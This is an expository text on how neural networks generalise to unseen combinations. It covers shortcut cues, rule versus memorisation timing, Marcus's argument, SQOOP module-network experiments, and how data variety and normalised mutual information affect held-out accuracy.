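Lippl and Stachenfeld then trained ordinary networks on pictures placed side by side, where the category of each picture stood for an item. They trained convolutional networks on handwritten digits, and residual networks and Vision Transformers on small photographs. Residual networks are deeper convolutional networks with connections that skip layers, and Vision Transformers divide a picture into patches and relate them to one another.

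A sum of the kind the theory describes predicted the networks' outputs well, although their design doesn't limit them to sums. On the addition task, the answers to new pairs were too small by a roughly constant factor, as the formula predicts, with more scatter for the residual networks and Vision Transformers. The distortion shrank when more items appeared with every partner in training. It also shrank when the two digits were further apart, which makes it harder for a convolutional network's small filters to respond to both at once. The effect of distance was much weaker in Vision Transformers. On the context task, the networks scored below chance in the hardest version and above chance in the two easier ones, where the context is a poorer guide.

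The match is qualitative, since the theory does not give the size of the distortion in a trained network. The residual networks and Vision Transformers also did not fit their training data perfectly, which may have affected their results. A sum can solve these tasks, so the experiments do not show that networks are limited to sums on other tasks.

### Which part wins

In the credit calculation, the lever and the dial tie because the model's features respond equally to both. Real inputs are rarely so balanced. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) tested what networks do when several parts of a picture predict the answer equally well, in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* Their method, WCST-ML, is named after the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a patient must notice that the rule for sorting cards has changed.

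Their pictures showed simple figures that varied in colour, shape, size and orientation. In the training set the four properties always changed together, so every picture with label 1, for example, had the same colour, shape and size and a similar orientation. In a grid of all the combinations, these pictures lie on the diagonal, like the seven bold cells of the lever table. The test pictures came from the whole grid. If a network gave a small blue triangle the label that went with blue in training, it was using colour.

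The researchers trained three types of network with three labels, ten times each from different random starting weights. All three relied on colour, with accuracy near 100% when the colour label counted as correct. In the plain feedforward network and the Vision Transformer, accuracy for each other property was about one third, the chance level. The residual network also learned some size, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers removed colour as a cue, the networks relied on size instead.

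Scimeca and colleagues explain the order by simplicity. They measured how small a residual network could be and still learn to label pictures by each property with under 1% error. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. Earlier theoretical work had suggested that if a network's weights are picked at random, the chance of getting a particular function falls exponentially with the length of the function's shortest description. If so, far more weight settings use colour than orientation, and training is more likely to end at one that uses colour. To test this, the researchers built networks that used orientation, altered their weights slightly and retrained them on the diagonal set. The networks gradually switched to colour.

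This supports the explanation, but four properties are a small sample. The match is also imperfect, because networks chose size more often than shape, yet those that used shape withstood larger changes to their weights. In photographs of faces, age, gender and ethnicity predicted the label equally well, but the networks favoured ethnicity. None of the three alone accounted for the networks' perfect scores on the diagonal, so the networks were probably also using something else in the photographs.

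In the lever machine, the stored link is simpler than the rule. To use the link, a network reads one number and recalls one of seven lamps, but to use the rule it has to read two numbers and combine them. The rule can become the simpler option as the data include more pairings, because the table of links gets longer and the rule does not. Which link a network stores may depend on how the designer draws the machine. If the lever's number is a bright colour and the dial's is a small pointer, the network will probably store the lever's link.

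### Rule time and memorisation time

A network may also learn a rule and memorise its training examples, but at different speeds. Wang, Finn and Liu (2026), in *The two clocks and the innovation window*, measured both speeds in models that generate pictures. Each picture had 36 black or white pixels, divided into groups of equal size, and the rule was that every group contained an even number of black pixels. Larger groups made the rule harder. Most of the models were diffusion transformers, which learn to turn random noise into a picture.

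The rule time is the training step at which more than 90% of the generated pictures obey the rule, and the memorisation time is the step at which more than 10% are exact copies of training pictures. Between these two steps, a model produces pictures that are both correct and new.

The time needed to learn the rule rose about tenfold with each extra pixel in a group, from about 1,000 steps for groups of two to 10,000 for groups of three and 100,000 for groups of four. With groups of nine or more, no model learned the rule within a million steps. The memorisation time hardly depended on the rule, but grew with the number of training pictures, N, roughly as 35 × N^1.14, which gives about 95,000 steps for 1,024 pictures and 460,000 for 4,096.

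A harder rule takes longer to learn, but memorising the pairs takes about the same time, so beyond some difficulty the model memorises first. With groups of six, the models failed to learn the rule from 1,024 or 2,048 pictures but learned it from 4,096 or more. Larger models learned the rule and memorised the pairs sooner, so size alone did not reliably widen the gap between the two times. Wang and colleagues also found two distinct times in GPT-style models, which generate one symbol after another, and similar behaviour with other rules and with Sudoku.

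If memorisation time keeps shrinking as the number of distinct examples falls, a model would store seven lever pairings almost at once. This extrapolates from thousands of pictures to seven pairings, and from generating pictures to predicting a lamp.

The models may also have learned less than a rule before the memorisation time. With groups of three pixels, only four of the eight possible groups are allowed, and a model that has stored those four can combine them into millions of new pictures. For groups of up to twelve pixels, Wang and colleagues found that most of the correct groups their models generated had appeared in the training set. The new pictures were mainly new arrangements of stored groups. The rule time could therefore be when a model finishes storing a small table of allowed groups.

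### One network, rules and facts

A network can store examples and still learn a rule. In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) analysed training sets in which most labels follow a rule and the rest are random. A learner must apply the rule to new inputs and also memorise the random labels, just as an English speaker must know both the regular "jump, jumped" and the irregular "go, went".

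The rule in their model labels each input by the sign of a weighted sum of its numbers, where the weights are hidden. A linear model can only compute such a sum, so it has to trade off learning the rule against storing the random labels. If it had exactly the right weights, it would get half of the random labels wrong. Kernel models have spare capacity, and two quantities describe how they use it. The first measures how strongly the features respond linearly to the input, which helps the model learn the rule. The second measures the rest of the response, which helps it store the random labels.

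For kernel models trained with squared error, Farné and colleagues found the balance between storage and rule learning at which a model stores every fact and is also as accurate on new inputs as any model of this kind can be. A model that favours storage more than this learns the rule less well, and one that favours the rule more must forget some facts to reach its best accuracy. With 10% random labels and about 2.2 examples per input dimension, the models' lowest error on new inputs was 20.8%, close to the theoretical minimum of 20.1%. The gap widens with more data, because these models need about four times as many examples to halve their error, while the best possible method needs twice as many.

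The researchers then trained convolutional networks on 6,144 photographs, of which 1,228 showed cars with random labels and the rest showed cats and dogs with correct labels. They froze each network's internal features and refitted only its last layer, with varying penalties on large weights. With the penalty that gave the best results on new cats and dogs, a network with random features forgot the labels of many cars, and a trained two-layer network forgot fewer. A trained four-layer network still gave every car its training label. Farné and colleagues do not claim that depth alone explains the difference.

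The ability to store pairs therefore doesn't explain why a model trained on the faulty lever data fails. In the Rules-and-Facts model, thousands of different inputs all push the rule's weights in the same direction, while each random label affects the model through a single example. Each lever has only one partner, so the lever data give the rule no such advantage over the seven stored links.

### New parts and Marcus's argument

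The lever pairings that the faulty generator leaves out combine familiar parts, whereas an older argument by Gary Marcus concerns unfamiliar parts. *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (Marcus, 1998) treats an input as a list of features that are each on or off, and defines the training space as every input whose feature values all occurred in training. Marcus argued that the standard networks of the time could not extend one-to-one functions, such as copying the input, beyond this space.

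Gary Marcus trained a small network to copy ten-digit binary numbers. When he trained it on all 1,024 of them, it learned the task. When he trained it only on even numbers, which end in 0, it copied the other digits of an odd number but still wrote 0 at the end. Changing the learning rate, the number of hidden units or layers, or the order of the examples did not change this.

Networks store the pairs because of back-propagation, the standard training method, which changes each connection in proportion to its contribution to the error. Connections from an input unit that is always off contribute nothing and never change. Connections into an output unit change according to that unit's errors alone, so training nine units to copy does not help the tenth. Earlier training on the last digit did not help either. After Marcus taught a network to copy all the numbers and then to reverse the digits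 of even ones, it failed to reverse odd ones.

The argument depends on how the network represents its input. In his 2003 chapter, Marcus points out that a network with a single unit for a whole number, whose activity is the number itself, has only one connection to learn and so can copy any number. Without the "mod 7" step, the lever machine's lamp would be the lever plus the setting. A linear network with one such unit for each would learn two weights that add up to 2, and gradient descent from zero would make both equal to 1. This would be the correct rule, but only because the rule happens to treat both numbers equally. The network would still add them if the true rule were another formula that fits the training pairs.

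Marcus's argument covers a new lever, but not lever 3 with the dial at 5. If the network has one unit for each lever and each setting, every feature of that input occurred in training, so the pairing is inside the training space. He explicitly left open how well networks generalise there, and mentioned parity, whether the number of ones in the input is odd or even, as a case where they sometimes fail.

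### Rule cases hidden from training

Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, tested small transformers on parity with one case missing. The data came from cellular automata, rows of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update at every step by a fixed local rule. In the simplest automaton, a cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of ones. Gray hid one of the eight possible three-cell patterns by leaving out the training error wherever that pattern occurred, so the network was never trained directly on the correct answer for it.

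Changing any one cell of a pattern changes the answer, so the patterns most similar to the hidden one all have the opposite answer. Gray proved that several standard methods that predict from similarity must therefore get the hidden pattern wrong. A two-layer transformer could still get it right, because a wrong answer for the hidden pattern led to errors in later steps, where training corrected the network.

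Whether the network recovered hidden cases depended on how Gray trained it. The clearest comparison used a rule that looks at five cells, with eight of its 32 patterns hidden. In two of the three methods, the network predicted four steps in a row, using each prediction as the input for the next. In "soft unrolling" it passed on its predicted probabilities, which let the error signal from later steps flow back smoothly, while in "hard unrolling" it first rounded them to 0 or 1.

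| Training method | Accuracy on hidden patterns | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| One step only | 63.1% | 0 of 10 |
| Four steps, hard unrolling | 65.5% | 1 of 10 |
| Four steps, soft unrolling | 96.7% | 10 of 10 |

The one-step networks had learned nothing about the hidden patterns, since always giving the most common answer among them would score 62.5%. The three-cell parity rule was harder, because only seven patterns remained visible. With soft unrolling and 50 passes through the data, 8 of 80 runs succeeded. With 220 passes on the patterns that had failed at first, 47 of 60 succeeded. Accuracy on the hidden pattern stayed near zero until accuracy on the visible ones reached about 85%, perhaps because the network's other mistakes had until then masked the errors caused by the hidden pattern.

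Gray repeated the test with chains of two operations on whole numbers, using seven operations and training the network on 48 of the 49 ordered pairs. On four held-out pairs that Gray analysed closely, accuracy ranged from 28% to 73% when the network wrote out the intermediate steps, and from 6% to 33% when it did not. The nearest-neighbour method scored 0%.

These results refute the claim that transformers can only interpolate between similar examples, but not Marcus's narrower argument, because the hidden pattern was inside his training space. Each of its three cells had appeared as both 0 and 1 in other patterns, and the answer was one of two familiar outputs.

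The data must also contain enough information to determine the answers. Gray checked that a single step never determines the hidden answers, while two steps determine them completely. The faulty lever data consist of single steps, so no training method could recover the missing lamps from them. A different machine could supply the evidence if each lamp's number became the next dial setting and the records showed only the second lamp. Pulling lever 3 with the dial at 5 would then affect a result that the learner can see.

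## What happens when objects seen only in fixed pairs are paired anew?

Fixed partners can mislead a network even when they reveal nothing about the answer, as with the two levers that always stand side by side at random heights. A clean experiment on this fault uses letters. In *Systematic Generalization* (2018), presented at a conference in 2019, Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues trained networks on a synthetic dataset called SQOOP (Spatial Queries On Object Pairs).

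### Letters with one partner

In each SQOOP example, the network sees a small picture of five scattered letters or digits and must answer a yes-or-no question such as "Is A left of B?" There are 36 objects (A to Z and 0 to 9) and four relations (left of, right of, above and below). The two objects in a question always differ, so there are 36 × 35 × 4 = 5,040 possible questions.

For each object in first place, the generator picks k objects for second place, where k is called the pair variety, and writes training questions only about those pairings, in all four relations. At k = 1, A might be paired only with B, so the network sees "Is A left of B?" and "Is A above B?" but never "Is A left of C?" This gives 144 training questions and 4,896 test questions. Every version has about a million training pictures, so each question comes with nearly 7,000 pictures at k = 1, against about 200 at k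 = 35, where the network trains on every question. A failure at k = 1 is therefore not due to a shortage of pictures.

The generator picks each partner independently, so two first objects can share a partner and the data at k = 1 are not strictly one-to-one. On average, about 13 of the 36 objects never appear second in a training question. Some test questions therefore put a familiar object in a position it never held in training, as well as beside a new partner.

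The generator chooses yes or no with equal probability and then draws a picture to match, so the answer cannot be predicted from the question alone better than chance. The second object, however, can always be predicted from the first. A network can therefore treat A and B as one unit and learn to detect the arrangement "A with B on its right" without learning to find B by itself, which a question about C and B would require.

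The generator prevents some shortcuts. Both objects in the question are always in the picture, so their presence doesn't reveal the answer. When the answer to "Is A left of B?" is no, the generator also ensures that A is left of some other object and B is right of some other object. A network therefore cannot succeed by checking only whether A has anything to its right, or B anything to its left, because both are true in every picture.

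A's position still provides a weaker clue. In a "no" picture, these conditions force the order from left to right to be another object, B, A, another object. In a "yes" picture, A is the left one of two objects. If the program draws positions uniformly at random, a network that ignores B and answers yes whenever A lies in the left two fifths of the picture will be right about 73% of the time, however the objects are paired. A held-out score of around 70% is therefore poor evidence that a network compares the two objects.

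### Networks without a built-in structure

Bahdanau and colleagues tested four general designs for answering questions about pictures, and two of them learned the task. FiLM is a convolutional network in which the question scales and shifts the image features. MAC runs a sequence of 12 units, each of which attends to some words of the question and some parts of the picture. With all the questions in training, both made errors on fewer than 1% of new pictures. At k = 1, MAC's error was only 0.2% in training but 13.7% on held-out pairings. FiLM's error on held-out pairings was 34.7%, where guessing gives 50%.

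Both networks did better when each object had more partners. MAC's error fell to 9.2% with two partners for each object and to 0.5% with 18. But even with 18, some runs of each network still had an error rate of about 2%, which Bahdanau and colleagues counted as a failure because the questions are so simple.

At k = 1, FiLM's error was about 30% in every run, while 3 of MAC's 15 runs had an error near 0.5%. In those successful runs, one MAC unit attended strongly to the first object word and another to the second. The training data at k = 1 does not require the units to split the words this way, so whether they do seems to be largely luck. MAC's error was 28.7% with one unit and 9.1% with 24, perhaps because having more units makes it more likely that some unit attends to each word. Penalising large weights, a common remedy for overfitting, increased the error. The runs varied so much that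 Bahdanau and colleagues did not consider any of these changes to have closed the gap.

The other two designs never learned to answer all the questions, even at high pair variety, so we can learn little about fixed pairs from their failures. The first, a plain convolutional network joined to a recurrent network that processed the question, overfitted. The second, a Relation Network, which compares every pair of regions in the picture, made little progress in training.

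### Trees and chains

A neural module network builds a new network for each question from smaller networks called modules. Bahdanau and colleagues used three modules, one for each object word and one for the relation, and connected them in different ways. In the tree layout, each object module receives the picture, and the relation module combines their outputs. In the chain layout, the first object module passes its output to the second, which passes its own to the relation module.

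The tree made almost no errors on any version of SQOOP, including k = 1. The chain scored barely above chance at k = 1 and failed badly even at k = 18, although it had little difficulty when every question occurred in training. When the researchers also gave every module in the chain direct access to the picture, the chain did about as well as FiLM and MAC.

Five chain networks trained at k = 1 hardly agreed with one another on the test questions, scoring 0.05 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their answers to new pairings were close to random, whereas networks that rely on colour all learn the same wrong rule.

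The tree does better because its module for B has the same weights whether B comes first or second in the question, and it receives the picture unprocessed by the module for A. What it learned about finding B therefore carries over to a new position and a new partner. In the chain, the second module receives features that the first has already processed, so at k = 1 the module for B may have been trained only on the output of the module for A. The designer supplies the tree, which builds in the knowledge that the two objects can be found separately.

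### Learning the layout

Bahdanau and colleagues then tested whether a network could discover this structure by itself. They gave it a probability of using the tree instead of the chain, and let training adjust that probability. They tried two types of module. "Residual" modules have separate weights for each word, while "Find" modules share weights across all words, and each word only rescales the activity.

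| Module type | Starting probability of tree | Error, 1 partner | Final probability, 1 partner | Error, 18 partners | Final probability, 18 partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | 0.1 | 31.9% | 0.08 | 4.0% | 0.59 |
| Residual | 0.5 | 1.6% | 0.56 | 0.2% | 0.99 |
| Residual | 0.9 | 0.2% | 0.96 | 0.1% | 1.00 |
| Find | 0.1 | 47.5% | 0.00 | 5.1% | 0.02 |
| Find | 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.94 | 0.2% | 1.00 |
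| Find | 0.9 | 0.4% | 1.00 | 0.1% | 1.00 |

Networks that initially favoured the chain mostly kept it. Both layouts can fit the training questions, so at k = 1 training does little to move a network from one to the other. The effect of pair variety shows most clearly in the Residual networks that started at 0.5, which did not settle on a layout with one partner but moved to the tree with 18. Even a starting probability of 0.1 is optimistic for a more complicated task, which would have far more than two possible layouts.

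The networks that settled on neither layout still had an error rate of only 1.6%. Bahdanau and colleagues tested the two layouts inside these networks separately and found that the tree was right about 99% of the time and the chain about 60%. The network averages the two layouts' outputs to get its answer, and the chain's near-random output seldom outweighed the tree's.

In a further test, the researchers fixed the tree but let each module learn which words of the question to attend to. The average error was 27.2% at k = 1 and 2.8% at k = 2. At k = 2, nine of the ten runs were almost perfect and the tenth had an error of 26%, whereas only one of MAC's ten runs had an error below 1%. So a second partner was nearly enough for a network that already had the right layout, but not for MAC.

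Training can also steer a network toward a good layout by adding a pressure that does not come from the questions. Vani, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Iterated learning for emergent systematicity in VQA*, borrowed one from theories of how languages evolve. At intervals, they replaced the part of their system that writes a layout for each question with a fresh copy, which had limited time to learn the layouts its predecessor wrote. Layouts with a regular structure are easier to learn, so they tended to survive. This improved accuracy on new types of question in two other visual datasets, but they still gave the system some correct layouts, 100 in one experiment. They did not test the method on SQOOP.

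### When the pictures contain only the pair

In SQOOP, only the questions have fixed pairs. Each picture shows five objects, most of them chosen at random, so a network sees A beside many other letters, including ones never paired with A in a training question. *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix, 2021) removed this extra exposure with a variant in which each training picture contains only the two objects in its question, and each object appears with a single partner. Held-out accuracy changed as follows.

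| Network | Five objects in each picture | Only the pair in each picture |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, Find modules | 99.8% | 84% |
| Tree, Residual modules | 99.96% | 88.5% |
| MAC | 84% | 66% |
| FiLM | 70% | 77% |

Even the tree networks, with the correct layout supplied, now made errors on 11% to 16% of the questions. A likely reason is that a module trained only to tell D from G can find D by any mark that G lacks, such as D's straight left stroke. That stops working when the new partner is P, which has the same stroke. The tree can keep the two searches separate, but it can't make either one learn what a letter looks like in general. FiLM improved, perhaps because pictures with two objects are less cluttered, but D'Amario and colleagues don't explain why.

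They also examined which parts of a module network should be separate, using handwritten digits that varied in colour, size and lighting, with only some of the 450 combinations in training. Networks did best when each group of related subtasks, such as those about colour, had its own image-processing stage. Using one stage for all subtasks or a separate stage for each did worse. Accuracy differed between designs by up to about 15 percentage points in some cases. Training on ten times as many pictures of the same combinations did not improve accuracy on new combinations in the two tasks where they tried this. On CLEVR-CoGenT, a more complex dataset of three-dimensional shapes in which the test swaps the colours of cubes and cylinders, the grouped design raised accuracy from 73.2% to 77.3% but lowered accuracy on familiar combinations from 98.0% to 94.4%.

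### SyncNet

SQOOP at k = 1 is still hard for networks that must find the structure themselves. Willems, Sun and Schuller (2026), in *Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks*, tried an idea from neuroscience, that brain areas exchange information best when their rhythms are in step. Their network, SyncNet, divides the regions of a picture among six modules. Each module holds some content and a phase, which can be pictured as the position of a clock hand. All modules write to one shared channel, and messages pass at full strength between modules whose phases match and not at all between modules whose phases are at right angles. The phases change over eight rounds of communication. A separate module answers the question without access to the picture, so all its information about the picture must come through the channel.

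Willems and colleagues compared SyncNet with six other models on newly generated SQOOP data, training each model five times. Among them were FiLM, a Transformer and a Shared Workspace network, which also restricts communication between its parts but selects messages by content. A question-only model, which never sees the picture, provides the baseline, which is 50% on SQOOP because the two possible answers are equally likely. The models that used the picture reached near-perfect accuracy on new pictures of familiar pairings at every setting, but differed on the held-out pairings.

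| Partners per object | SyncNet | Best of the other models | Lead in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.9% | 67.8% | 5.1 |
| 2 | 81.1% | 77.2% | 3.9 |
| 4 | 96.3% | 90.4% | 5.9 |

With 8, 18 or 35 partners, SyncNet, FiLM, the Transformer and the Shared Workspace all did about equally well. Willems and colleagues say SyncNet's advantage is largest when it has seen the fewest combinations, but its lead was slightly larger with four partners than with one.

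The result at k = 1 is also modest because it is no better than the 73% or so that a network could reach by finding the first object and ignoring the second. It is below the 86% that MAC averaged in 2018, although the two experiments trained their networks differently, and Willems and colleagues did not test MAC. They also left out module networks, arguing that these do well on SQOOP only when a person supplies both the layout and the assignment of words. With batches of 2,048 examples and other adjustments, they trained the Relation Network and the plain network reliably, so the failures of these networks in 2018 were problems of optimisation.

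To test whether synchrony caused the lead, Willems and colleagues trained from scratch a version whose modules chose messages by content instead of phase. It scored 72.5% at k = 1, practically the same as the original. Other ways of routing messages scored between 69.3% and 70.2%, within the variation between runs. Replacing the modules' separate recurrent networks with a shared one lowered the score to 67.0%, though that version also had fewer parameters. When the researchers removed each module's learned preference for certain regions, every run ended at chance.

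The trained SyncNet depended on its phases. Freezing them after training lowered accuracy by 22.8 percentage points, to chance, and swapping the regions that the modules held lowered it by about as much. So SyncNet uses synchrony, but a network that learns without it does just as well. The successful versions all divide the picture among modules in a stable way. This is similar to the lesson from the tree, although SyncNet's division is learned and less effective.

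SyncNet's lead also did not extend to Sort-of-CLEVR, a task with questions about relations among six shapes and no held-out combinations. SyncNet scored 91.9% and FiLM scored 95.5%. SyncNet was weakest on questions involving three objects.

### Beyond 36 letters

Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026), in *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, used simpler pictures, rows of ten pixels in which each object was a single numbered pixel. They trained small Transformers to match these pictures to captions such as "3 is on the left of 8". The training set showed every object alone but only some of the objects in pairs, and the test used pairs made entirely of the other objects. Accuracy rose with the number of objects that appeared in training pairs, while varying their positions made little difference.

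In a simplified one-layer version, one part of the network attended mainly to the right-hand object, whatever its identity. When the researchers removed the position signal behind this, the network's ability to tell left from right fell to near chance. A network trained on enough different objects can therefore learn to detect position independently of identity, without being given a tree. However, each object was paired with all the others in training, so the result does not show that the same would happen if each object had only one partner.

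SQOOP lets its designer change the pair variety while keeping everything else nearly fixed. Willems and colleagues point out that no standard larger benchmark allows this. But SQOOP covers only four simple relations among 36 clean symbols, and strong results on it concern recombination, not reasoning in general. The networks also start from random weights, so a failure at k = 1 usually means that training never produced the separate skills.

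Large pretrained models can fail in a different way. In *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), vision-language models judged whether construction workers were in danger of being struck by machines. Their internal representations captured the spatial arrangement well enough, but the presence of both a worker and a machine outweighed it and produced false alarms. This resembles treating a pair as one unit, except that the models represented the information needed for the right answer.

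Examples in the prompt can sometimes help a model use such information. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, tested models on pictures that contradict what is usual, such as a peacock with three legs or objects in an unusual arrangement. Sixteen solved examples raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL, an open model with 235 billion parameters, by 27.2 percentage points on such pictures, but by only 2.9 points on ordinary ones. On the spatial relations task, the gain on unusual pictures was 12.3 points. The 8-billion-parameter version got slightly worse at that task with the examples, which suggests that examples help little when the underlying skill is weak.

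## Does more data help, or only more varied pairings?

SQOOP's designers increased the variety of pairs but not the number of pictures, so they didn't test whether more pictures would have helped a network trained on fixed pairs. Generating more data is often the first thing a designer tries. In *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization* (2025), del Río, Florea and colleagues tried both more data and more varied pairs on one task.

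### Cubes and cylinders in eight colours

Their generator draws pictures of three to ten objects, each a sphere, cube or cylinder with a colour, a size and a material. A transformer receives each picture with a written description in which some words are masked, and must fill in the missing property. The full training set has 75,000 pictures.

Spheres appear in every colour, but cubes and cylinders appear only in some colours during training. The researchers held out the remaining combinations for testing. The simple rule is to identify the shape from its outline, whatever its colour. With eight colours, accuracy on cubes and cylinders, averaged over three runs, was as follows.

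| Property to predict | Familiar combinations | Held-out combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 99.6% | 0.6% |
| Colour | 94.1% | 50.5% |
| Size | 98.0% | 91.2% |
| Material | 96.9% | 87.8% |

A network that guessed evenly among three shapes would get about 33% of the held-out objects right. An accuracy of 0.6% means that the network consistently picks a wrong shape, and it must have learned to do so from the training pairings. Suppose that training shows red cubes and red spheres but no red cylinders. A network can identify spheres by their outline and label every other red object a cube. This rule fits every training picture but labels every red cylinder a cube. A network that only ruled out spheres and guessed between the other two shapes would be right half the time.

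Accuracy far below chance is therefore a sign of a stored pair, as it was for the networks trained on random Latin squares. The sign is visible only if the test contains only held-out pairings. If half the test were familiar combinations, the shape scores would average about 50%, and a very consistent network would look mediocre. A wrong rule about colour would produce the same low accuracy as a stored table.

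The colour score fell much less, to 50.5%, still well above the chance level of one in eight. Del Río and colleagues point out that the network receives the picture in small patches. It can read an object's colour from a single patch but needs several to work out the shape, so colour is easier to learn separately. The scores for size and material also fell, although every combination of the two had occurred in training, so the network apparently stored objects partly as wholes.

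### More pictures or more colours

The researchers then trained on different shares of the data, with either 8 or 216 colours. The table shows the accuracy on shape.

| Share of the 75,000 pictures | 8 colours, familiar | 8 colours, held-out | 216 colours, familiar | 216 colours, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One eighth | 97.1% | 2.1% | 45.1% | 43.3% |
| One quarter | 99.0% | 1.2% | 89.1% | 81.0% |
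| One half | 99.2% | 0.6% | 94.4% | 88.4% |
| All | 99.6% | 0.6% | 96.3% | 90.0% |

With 8 colours, an eightfold increase in pictures lowered held-out accuracy, already close to zero, from 2.1% to 0.6%. With the more varied pairings of 216 colours, more pictures did help. A quarter of the pictures was enough for 81.0%, but with only an eighth the network had not learned even the familiar combinations.

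Almost all of the 89-point gain came after the number of colours passed 27. Going from 8 colours to 27 raised held-out accuracy only to 1.5%, while 64 colours gave 48.5% and 125 gave 81.8%. A designer who had stopped at 27 would have concluded that variety doesn't help. Accuracy at naming the colour in familiar combinations fell modestly, from 94.1% to 88.1%, while the number of possible answers grew 27-fold.

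More colours may have helped because the network could no longer store all the links. Del Río and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the width of the network. Narrower networks trained on 8 colours still scored between 0.0% and 0.2% on held-out shapes. Networks two and four times as wide, trained on 216 colours, did slightly better than the original, at 93.5% and 92.4% respectively. The results from the wider networks count against the explanation. The results from the narrower networks are weaker evidence, because even a narrow network can store a table with eight colours.

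Similarity between colours may also play a part. The palettes divide the range of red, green and blue into equal steps, so most colours in a palette of 216 have close neighbours. A held-out red cylinder may then closely resemble training cylinders in slightly different shades. Seven numbered levers don't resemble one another in this way, so a designer can't count on the same gain with them.

### Fewer colours per picture, and shifted colours

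Two other changes were meant to weaken the link between colour and shape without enlarging the palette. The first, called "burstiness", limits a training picture to at most three colours with a set probability, so the network can rely less on colour to tell objects apart. The second shifts the hue of the whole picture by a random amount during training. Both worked best with 64 colours.

| Training with 64 colours | Held-out shape | Held-out colour |
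|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 48.5% | 73.0% |
| Three colours at most, in half the pictures | 60.5% | 73.8% |
| Three colours at most, in every picture | 63.3% | 58.7% |
| Largest random hue shift | 63.8% | 68.6% |

Limiting the colours in every picture raised shape accuracy by 14.8 points and lowered colour accuracy by 14.3. Limiting them in half the pictures kept most of the shape gain with almost no loss on colour. With 216 colours, the full limit added only 2.4 points on shape and lost 20.6 on colour. The hue shift lowered colour accuracy less, by about 4 points. Neither change helped on the 8-colour data, where held-out shape accuracy stayed below 1% throughout. Both could strengthen a separation of shape and colour that the palette already made possible, but 8 colours were too few to allow one.

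### Normalised mutual information

A designer would like to know before training how strongly two attributes are tied together. Mutual information measures this in bits, as the uncertainty about one attribute that disappears when the other is known:

I(shape; colour) = H(shape) − H(shape | colour).

Normalised mutual information (NMI) scales the result by the entropies of the two attributes, usually by dividing by their average. It is 0 when the attributes are independent and 1 when each determines the other. In the lever data, the NMI between lever and setting is 1 with one setting per lever, 0.64 with two and 0 with all seven.

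To separate the effect of NMI from that of palette size, del Río and colleagues built datasets with a fixed number of colours and varied how many colours the cubes and cylinders shared. Across palettes of 8, 64 and 216 colours, NMI correlated at −0.79 with held-out accuracy on shape, so networks were generally more accurate when the shapes shared more colours. At the same NMI, larger palettes still gave higher accuracy.

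NMI can fall even when colour remains just as good a clue to shape. Suppose that the three shapes are equally common, that spheres take every colour, and that each colour goes with either cubes or cylinders, never both. Knowing the colour then removes 0.67 bits of uncertainty about the shape, whether there are 8 colours or 216. But going from 8 colours to 216 raises the entropy of colour from 3 bits to 7.75, so the NMI falls from 0.29 to 0.14. The table that a network needs in order to use the clue also grows from 8 entries to 216. NMI is a useful warning sign, but a designer should read it together with a count of the partners.

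The researchers also looked for signs of this inside the networks. They subtracted a network's internal code for a red cube from its code for a red cylinder, did the same for a green cube and a green cylinder, and compared the two differences. Networks whose differences were more nearly parallel did better on held-out shapes, with a correlation of 0.73. Parallel differences mean that the network represents the change from cube to cylinder in the same way for every colour.

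### The same result with other pictures

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) ran a stricter version of the comparison in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* They gave each of two attributes n possible values and let each value occur with exactly k partners, where k is the pair variety. When they trained a convolutional network on one-to-one data, with three values and one partner each, it labelled familiar combinations almost perfectly but did 60 to 80 points worse on new ones. The gap stayed large with four times as many pictures. The true gap is probably wider, because the researchers deliberately picked the training checkpoint that did best on the test.

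When training included two of the three possible partners, the networks still failed on some attributes. Recognition of handwritten digits fell by about 78 points when a digit appeared in a new colour. In every dataset, though, recognition of at least one attribute hardly declined, as in the earlier experiments where networks relied on colour and ignored shape.

Held-out accuracy depended on the share of all combinations that training covered. Below about 10% it was at chance, between 25% and 75% it reached 60–80%, and above 75% it exceeded 90% on most datasets. A proof in the same work shows that if a network represents each object as the sum of one vector for its first attribute and another for its second, two partners for each value are enough to get every new combination right. In ordinary training, however, the networks developed such sums only after training had covered most of the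 combinations.

*Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) includes a network that receives the true properties of every object instead of the picture. This network also lost accuracy on unseen combinations when its training set covered fewer combinations, so poor image recognition is not the only cause of the drop.

### Commands and sentences

The answer is the same for language tasks, with one exception that matters for designers. In *Data Factors for Better Compositional Generalization*, Zhou, Jiang and Bansal (2023) trained small transformers from scratch on SCAN, a synthetic dataset from 2018 that pairs commands such as "run and turn around right" with sequences of actions. In the "Jump" test, the word "jump" appears in training only as a command by itself, and the network is then tested on longer commands that contain it. In the "Around Right"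 test, the training commands never combine "around" with "right". The researchers enlarged the training set with copies of the commands that used made-up verbs, and kept the number of training steps the same. They did something similar with two different splits of GeoQuery, a collection of human-written questions about geography.

| Training set | Jump | Around Right | GeoQuery, by query | GeoQuery, by question |
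|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.5% | 19.9% | 42.4% | 64.5% |
| 2 times | 77.4% | 73.0% | 45.9% | 69.1% |
| 20 times | 99.7% | 99.4% | 47.9% | 68.2% |
| 200 times | 99.9% | 99.0% | 45.7% | 65.5% |

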